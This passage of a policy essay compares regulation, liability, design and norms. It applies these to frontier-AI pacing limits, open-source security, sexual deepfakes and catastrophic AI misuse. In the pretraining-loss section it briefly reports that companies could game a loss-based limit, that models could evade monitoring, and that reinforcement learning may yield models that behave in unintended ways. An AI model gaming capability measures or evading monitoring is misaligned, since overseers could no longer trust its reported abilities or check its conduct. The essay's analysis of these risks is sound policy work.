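| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks later | about 2 months later (60–90 days) |
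| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks later | 3.5–5 months later (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days later | 126 days later (60 days) |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so the two sets of results are not independent. Both show a delay far shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is nearly speechless at how inadequate he finds the 14-day promise. Lifland calls it "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising the method.

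### A limit based on predicting text

On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI proposed two principles for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. There should be "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed people's intelligence, and developers should pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the proposal, reads this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That reading is too harsh if somebody independent judges the safeguards, but about right if each company judges its own.

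OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a measure called perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, or fragment of text. Perplexity depends on the probabilities *p* that it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

*perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)*

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, the pretraining loss.

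Unlike the computation threshold in Europe's AI Act, pretraining loss also reflects progress from more efficient training. OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, although Pachocki acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer view of its position (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). From these figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years, which outsiders could hardly have known otherwise. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code, and loss depends on the text used, so a common limit would need a test that every company could use.

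Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's figures on 4 December and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects to relying on loss because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall ability measure. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

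Kaplan also argues that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Both would be familiar failures, the first through formal compliance and the second through displaced harm. He would also track a model's ability after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki had already suggested combining loss with other measures, so the two companies are closer than they appear from the argument over perplexity.

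### Would a slowdown hold?

A handful of American companies build the most advanced models, and their leaders know each other, so the group is small enough for a voluntary accord. But Chinese developers are outside the accord, and Amodei estimates that they are usually only 6 to 12 months behind. A slowdown of a year or two among American companies alone could therefore erase their lead.

These companies compete for the same staff and customers year after year, which should help sustain norms among them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. This is a punishment that takes little effort, of the kind Ellickson described, though the only evidence for it is Amodei's account of his own company.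 The punishment also weakens if a company believes that the first to automate AI research will be permanently ahead, because that company, like the rancher who is about to move away, would have little to fear from later punishment.

The biggest problem with voluntary commitments is that outsiders struggle to verify them. A rival cannot easily tell whether Anthropic has really paused a training run, or what OpenAI does with a new model in its first two weeks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how much of its research is done by AI, and to work with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable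 pacing", not just occasional decisions to slow down.

The biologists of 1974 also gave up only a few months of work with little commercial value, while an AI company that waits may lose billions of dollars in sales to one that does not. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic thinks a pause would hold only if the leading companies joined and could show that they had slowed down. Amodei now wants a law that would require outside evaluators at every frontier company and let the government block dangerous training runs. Evaluators would make each company's conduct visible to the others, which could make even a voluntary limit easier to keep.

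## A procedure for choosing a response, tried on four cases

Rules, lawsuits, design changes, market pressure and norms each work only under certain conditions. A government can check most of those conditions before it chooses a response.

### Matching the tool to the problem

Governments often respond to a real problem with the wrong kind of rule, which Stephen Breyer called a mismatch in *Analyzing Regulatory Failure* (1979). His book *Regulation and Its Reform* (1982) develops this idea, arguing that each type of regulation suits a particular defect in a market. Controls on prices and new competitors make sense for an electricity grid, because a second set of power lines would be wasteful and a single supplier could otherwise overcharge. The Interstate Commerce Commission applied similar controls to trucking, where firms could easily compete. Congress lifted most of them in 1980, and the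 number of licensed carriers had more than doubled by 1990.

Pollution was another of Breyer's examples. Suppose one factory can cut its emissions for $100 a tonne and another for $500. A rule that makes each cut 10 tonnes costs them $6,000 in total. If the government instead sells permits to pollute, the second factory will buy permits and the first will make the whole 20-tonne cut for $2,000. The permits still need a binding cap and inspections, so fixing a mismatch often means writing a different rule. An essay in The American Prospect likewise defends rules on health, safety and the environment as a success overall, and argues that their failures follow patterns governments can learn to avoid.

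American agencies already have instructions to look for alternatives before they regulate, in Circular A-4, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2003. An agency planning a major rule should identify the problem, such as a market failure, and explain why a federal rule would handle it better than lawsuits, competition law or state action. It should then compare several options, including publishing information instead of imposing a requirement. Circular A-4 requires especially strong evidence for controls on prices or on entry to a competitive market, the controls Breyer criticised in trucking.

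The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is in force. OMB replaced it in November 2023, then rescinded the replacement and reinstated the original in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The change matters most for harms far in the future. The 2003 version generally discounts future benefits at 3% and 7% a year, while the 2023 version used 2%. Preventing $100 million of harm thirty years from now is worth about $55 million today at 2%, $41 million at 3% and $13 million at 7%.

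Cordes (2026), who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, calls the circular a "durable framework". But it guides agencies, not Congress, and an agency cannot decide that no rule is needed when Congress has ordered it to write one.

### Seven questions

The procedure below starts earlier than the circular, when a government has not yet decided whether to regulate at all.

| Question | Sign that points away from regulation | Response that then fits | What would reverse the verdict |
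|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What causes the harm, and who bears it? | Paying customers bear it and can see it | Market pressure, with published tests if needed | The harm falls on strangers, or customers cannot leave |
| 2. Can the injurer pay and be found? | Victims can trace the injurer, who has enough money or insurance | Liability | The harm exceeds the injurer's assets, or few victims would sue |
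| 3. Can a rule name the harm itself, or only a stand-in? | Only a stand-in that will soon go out of date | General law, or a duty to report accidents | Regulators can measure the harm, or update the stand-in quickly |
| 4. How cheap is evasion? | Most people could easily get round the rule | A design change, or action by a gatekeeper | A few firms control the other routes, or most people would give up |
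| 5. Who could change the design, and would they gain by it? | Somebody can, and would gain or needs only a little money | Technical design, with funding if needed | Whoever controls the design profits from the harm |
| 6. Is the harm reversible? | Money can make up for it, and a later rule would still work | Waiting and collecting evidence | The harm is permanent, or nobody can recall the product |
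| 7. Who is left unprotected if the alternative fails? | Few people, who have another remedy | The alternative alone | Many people, or people with no other protection |

Questions 1 and 2 come first because they show whether anyone already has a reason to prevent the harm. If customers or courts already provide that reason, a rule may add little. Questions 3 and 4 test the rule, and question 5 tests the main alternative to it. The last two questions concern the consequences of choosing wrongly, so their answers can outweigh all the others.

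An injurer who cannot be found, such as an anonymous robocaller, is a problem for regulation as well as for liability. The government then has to look for somebody else who can stop the harm, such as a phone company.

Four signs against regulation do not outweigh three in its favour just because there are more of them. The answers can also support a combination of responses, each covering a different part of the harm.

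### Wrong tool or weak rule?

When an existing rule is working badly, the fair comparison is between the alternative and the best version of the rule that the government could realistically achieve. The rule's poor performance alone does not show that regulation was a mistake.

Suppose a technology causes $100 million of harm a year. The present rule prevents $10 million of it, a properly enforced version would prevent $40 million, and an alternative that costs the same would prevent $30 million. If the government is certain to improve enforcement, the rule is weak but worth keeping. If the chance of improvement is only one in four, the rule can be expected to prevent $17.5 million, so the alternative is better. In this example, the improvement has to be at least two-thirds likely to justify keeping the rule.

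Four other explanations need ruling out before anyone calls regulation the wrong tool.

To check for poor enforcement, an analyst should find out how many of the people a rule targets have ever had it applied to them. Most Australian children who kept their social media accounts had not faced a serious age check, so their continued use is weak evidence of what a working check would do.

**Poor drafting.** A new Minnesota law bans "nudification" tools, which use AI to undress people in photographs. Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok can alter photographs, has sued to block the law. Masnick (2026) thinks people should shun such tools but calls the ban badly drafted and far too broad. In a later post, Masnick adds that the law counts the inner thigh as an intimate part and does not require that the image be non-consensual. In September a judge ruled against xAI because it had waited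 almost three months to sue, so the ruling does not settle whether the law is too broad. Both faults are evidence of a weak rule, because legislators could fix them by amending the definitions.

A trial that starts when the law passes may be too short, because people may not have to obey the law until a year or more later. The trial should start when they have to obey, and it needs an end date.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, say that regulation fails when it misses its stated objectives or does net harm. By that definition, a rule could fail and still be better than anything else available. A fair comparison therefore holds the alternative, and doing nothing, to the same standard as the rule. *What Is Government Failure*, from the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the line between government action and inaction is artificial,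 and that inaction can be a failure too.

### Four harms compared

The table applies the seven questions to four harms.

| | Car crash injuries | Flaws in open-source software | Sexual deepfakes | Catastrophic misuse of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears it | People in the car and outside it | Users and their customers | The person shown | Strangers, perhaps millions |
| Can the injurer pay and be found? | Usually found, often underinsured | Volunteers cannot pay | Often anonymous | Nobody could pay |
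| Can a rule name the harm? | Nearly: crash tests measure it well | Not until someone finds the flaw | Yes | Only stand-ins |
| Evasion | Difficult | Easy: volunteers can quit | Easy for users, harder for large platforms | Hard for large developers, easy with downloaded models |
| Who could change the design? | Carmakers | Maintainers, given time and money | AI developers, platforms and app stores | AI developers |
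| Reversible? | No | Often, if the repair comes first | Rarely | No |
| Left unprotected | Pedestrians | People who do not update | Mostly women and girls | Everyone |
| Best response | Regulation | Design with funding | Law and gatekeepers together | Rules in advance |

### Car crashes

Regulation is harder to justify for cars, because market pressure works unusually well there. Insurers' crash ratings have led carmakers to redesign their cars, and norms have also helped. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised that by 2022 nearly all their new American cars would have automatic emergency braking, which stops the car if the driver fails to react. They largely kept the promise, and probably acted sooner than a federal rule would have required.

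The promise, however, did not require cars to brake for pedestrians. A federal rule issued in 2024 required this in daylight and darkness, starting in September 2029. The government expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. The difference between the promise and the rule fits the first question in the procedure, because pedestrians are not the carmaker's customers.

Liability cannot fill the gap, because many American states let drivers carry as little as $25,000 of insurance for one person's injuries, and a serious injury can cost many times that. A safety standard is also easy to enforce, because there are few carmakers, inspectors can buy a car and crash it, and owners rarely remove equipment that came with it. The seat-belt evidence shows that drivers did not cancel the benefit by driving more carelessly.

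The carmakers' main trade group challenged the braking rule in court in 2025, arguing that available technology could not meet it. If the group is right, the government should relax or delay the standard, but the technical limits would not justify leaving pedestrian safety to the market.

### Flaws in open-source software

The economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated in 2024 that rewriting widely used open-source code once would cost about $4 billion, but that companies would have to spend $8.8 trillion if each wrote the code it uses for itself. Much of this code depends on a few volunteers.

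In 2024 a Microsoft engineer investigated why logging in to a computer was taking half a second too long, and found a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker, in a compression program called XZ Utils. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the trust of the program's overworked maintainer and taking over much of the work. Placing a legal duty of care on the maintainer would not have stopped an attacker who was willing to lie, but paying a second reviewer might have.

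Liability does not fit either. Volunteers earn no income from the code that they could use to pay damages, and open-source licences normally disclaim responsibility for faults. If volunteers faced lawsuits or heavy paperwork, many would stop, and the companies using their code would be worse off.

The companies could pay for the work, but each would rather someone else did. If a $200,000 security review saves each of 10,000 companies $100, it is worth $1 million in total, yet no company would buy it alone. This is a reason for governments or industry groups to fund maintenance, reviews and mathematical proofs like those that now cover parts of 123 libraries. After a serious flaw, Heartbleed, was found in the encryption library OpenSSL in 2014, large technology companies paid for two full-time developers to work on it. Nobody has good measurements of how many flaws such funding prevents, so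 the case for it rests more on the weakness of the alternatives than on direct evidence.

The verdict changes when a company sells a product containing open-source code. That company has customers, income and engineers, and can repair the code or pay someone who can. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 puts the main security duties on manufacturers and exempts volunteers who do not sell their software.

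### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video, made without a real person's consent, that shows them naked or having sex. Users of the forum site Reddit began making them of celebrities in 2017. Early software required skill, but by December 2025 people were using Grok to make thousands of sexualised images of women and girls directly on the social network X (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026).

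This harm is easier to define in law than most. A rule can forbid publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whatever software made it, so new techniques will not make the rule obsolete. But many offenders are anonymous, and they can easily move to another site.

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or fake, or to threaten to do so. It also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026) began enforcing this requirement a year later. It applies to services that mainly host material from their users, and violations can bring civil fines of up to $53,088, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

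The criminal part has produced the clearest results so far. In September 2026 James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act, received 15 years in prison. Ohio had no law specifically against deepfakes, so the federal offence filled a gap. But Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so the sentence does not show what someone would get for a deepfake alone. The Justice Department has also seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

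There is much less evidence about the removal duty. There seem to be no public figures on how many images platforms have removed by the deadline, and the FTC does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invites victims to complain if a platform misses the deadline. CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* reports that experts have questions about the agency's resources and priorities.

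Relying on platforms to remove images voluntarily had not worked well. Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 victims for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* and found the platforms' reporting systems hostile, opaque and ineffective. The sample is too small to show how common bad experiences are, but the victim of an image is not usually the customer a platform is trying to please.

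#### Did the Act move deepfakes elsewhere?

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) suggests that the Act had no deterrent effect at first. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed for good. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They used synthetic control, the method researchers had applied to age-check laws, to predict posting in each deepfake section from posting in the same site's other pornographic sections. They ran the same test on each of the other sections to see how unusual the result was.

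| Section | Posts per week compared with prediction | Rank among sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86% asked someone to make a sexual deepfake, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

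Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the bill and the closure mostly moved the activity to other sites, but former MrDeepfakes users probably cannot account for the whole increase elsewhere. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, and the rise on Website A alone was more than five times that. This comparison is rough, because posts on different sites are not equivalent and MrDeepfakes may have been busier near the end. AI image tools were also improving during 2025, which would increase posting in the deepfake sections but not in the comparison sections, so the method could count that increase as an effect of the law.

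The timing is also a problem. Posting on Website A began to climb in mid-March, before the House vote and around a British deadline for sites to assess illegal content. Website B's "AI-generated" label may also cover pictures of people who do not exist. Most importantly, the data end almost eight months before platforms had to remove anything. The study is good evidence that passing a law did not frighten people off these sites, but it cannot show whether the 48-hour duty works.

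#### Where gatekeepers can help

Ding and colleagues identify eleven kinds of technology that help people make, find, spread or profit from sexual deepfakes, including AI models, app stores, search engines and payment companies. The Act's removal duty mainly affects the sites where people post the images. It does little about an app that makes a fake nude of a classmate in minutes, and by the time a victim finds the image, others may have saved copies.

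An app store can remove such an app for everyone at once, and an AI developer can make its model refuse the request. MrDeepfakes said it closed because a "critical service provider" had withdrawn. But gatekeepers also push harm elsewhere. MrDeepfakes grew after Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018, and some services that lost their card payments have turned to cryptocurrency. Operators still lose some users with each move, and a site that people cannot find through a search engine or pay by card will attract fewer casual users.

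Law and gatekeepers make up for each other's weaknesses. The law can punish offenders whom police have identified, and it gives victims a claim that a platform cannot ignore. Gatekeepers can act against the tools and the anonymous users, but without the law they would do so mainly when a scandal threatened them.

The combination could also lead platforms to remove lawful images, because they face a fine for keeping a forbidden image but only an annoyed user for deleting a lawful one. Cole notes that free-speech advocates expect people to misuse the 48-hour deadline for censorship. Congress could reduce that danger by penalising false requests and giving the person who posted the image a quick appeal.

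### Catastrophic misuse of frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable models at any given time. The worry is that someone could use one to, for example, make a dangerous pathogen or shut down a country's power grid. No such attack has happened, so there is no record of losses to learn from.

In Shavell's model, rules are the better choice when an injurer could not pay for the harm, and few harms fit that condition better than this one. The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2022 that the Covid pandemic would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. An AI company worth $500 billion might have a one-in-1,000 chance each year of enabling a disaster costing $14 trillion. A precaution that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk would save the world an expected $7 billion a year, but it would save the company only $250 million, because the company cannot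 lose more than it has. A company that cared only about its expected losses would not take the precaution, even if it knew the risk exactly and courts never made mistakes.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to make liability work for AI catastrophes. When an AI system does a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. This would give companies a reason to take care while they can still pay. But it works only if a warning incident comes before the disaster, and a jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. The American government still licenses every nuclear reactor, even though operators contribute to an insurance pool of roughly $16 billion.

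The third question in the procedure counts against regulation. Nobody knows how to write a rule based on the dangerous ability itself, and stand-ins such as the amount of computation used in training go out of date. Normally that would be a reason to wait, but this harm would be permanent and the victims have no other protection.

Limited knowledge of the danger should therefore affect what the rules require more than whether they exist. Duties to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report serious incidents would still be useful if today's theories about the danger turned out to be wrong. They also produce the evidence needed for better rules. California took this approach in 2025 with SB 53, which required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The maximum fine was $1 million per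 violation, which is very little for such companies, so the law relied heavily on publicity.

Voluntary safeguards are better than nothing, but *Tech Companies Can’t Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone* (Walther, 2026) argues against relying on a handful of companies to prevent disaster. A company that spends more on safeguards than its rivals pays the whole cost but receives only a tiny share of the benefit.

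Rules for developers would be the wrong main tool if equally dangerous models were available from developers whom the rules could not reach. The government would then restrict a few companies without keeping the dangerous abilities from anyone.

### The case for resilience

That possibility is central to Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they argue that society can't rely only on making models behave well or keeping them out of the wrong hands. It also needs resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. They call this the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central.

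Resilience measures work no matter who built the model. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, and many have done so voluntarily since 2009. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is safer from any attacker, whether or not the attacker uses AI. These measures also help with natural epidemics and power cuts, so they would not be wasted if the worst fears about AI proved wrong.

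Some invented figures show how the balance could change. Suppose a rule halves the danger from the models it covers, which account for 60% of the total, and so reduces the total danger by 30%. Better defences that prevent 30% of the damage from any attack are equally effective, and the two together reduce expected damage by 51%. If models outside the rule spread until it covers only 20% of the danger, the rule's effect drops to 10%, while the defences still prevent 30%.

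Kapoor and colleagues also think that slow change in people and organisations will limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. That is a problem for their own proposal, because hospitals, water companies and local governments would have to build most of the defences, and such organisations change slowly. An attacker does not have to reform an institution first. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it against the risks, so resilience there may be falling behind.

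*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a more basic objection, though to an earlier essay by two of the three, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to transformative but "normal" technologies such as electricity. The reply argues that superintelligent AI would be so different that both governance and alignment research are extremely urgent. If that is right, defences designed for human attackers might not hold. Even against human attackers, the ability to recover is of limited value if a pathogen kills millions before a vaccine is ready.

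These replies are good reasons not to depend on resilience alone, but Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences. Much of resilience also needs policy, since a water company gains little from protecting the rest of the economy and may need a subsidy or a rule to do it. Their argument is strongest on how governments divide money and attention. A government that spends all its effort on rules for developers is betting that those rules will cover nearly all the dangerous models.

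### Where judgement decides

People can agree on every answer in the procedure and still choose differently. In the frontier AI example, suppose the rule costs $2 billion a year and halves the risk of a $14 trillion disaster. The rule is worth its cost if the yearly chance of disaster is above about one in 3,500. One expert may believe the chance is one in 1,000 and another one in 100,000, and no existing data can show which is closer. The choice then depends on how much a government should pay to reduce a risk it cannot measure.

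Other choices are about values. If a removal rule takes down 100 abusive images and 10 lawful ones, no calculation shows whether that is acceptable. Someone who has seen an abusive image circulate for years may accept far more mistakes than someone who has lost lawful work to a false complaint. Adding up the harms in money would hide this disagreement, because the analyst would first have to decide what each mistake is worth.

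Carvão and colleagues think no framework for analysing policy can be neutral, since somebody has to choose what it measures and how much each part counts. Their tool scores how strongly a bill emphasises aims such as safety or civil rights, and leaves users to decide which matter. The seven questions are biased too, because they are about signs that point away from regulation, which makes a rule the starting point. A reader who presumes against rules could reverse each question. The starting point should make no difference when the evidence is strong, as with seat belts, but it may decide the answer when the evidence is weak. Whoever uses the procedure should therefore state their starting point and say what evidence would change their mind.
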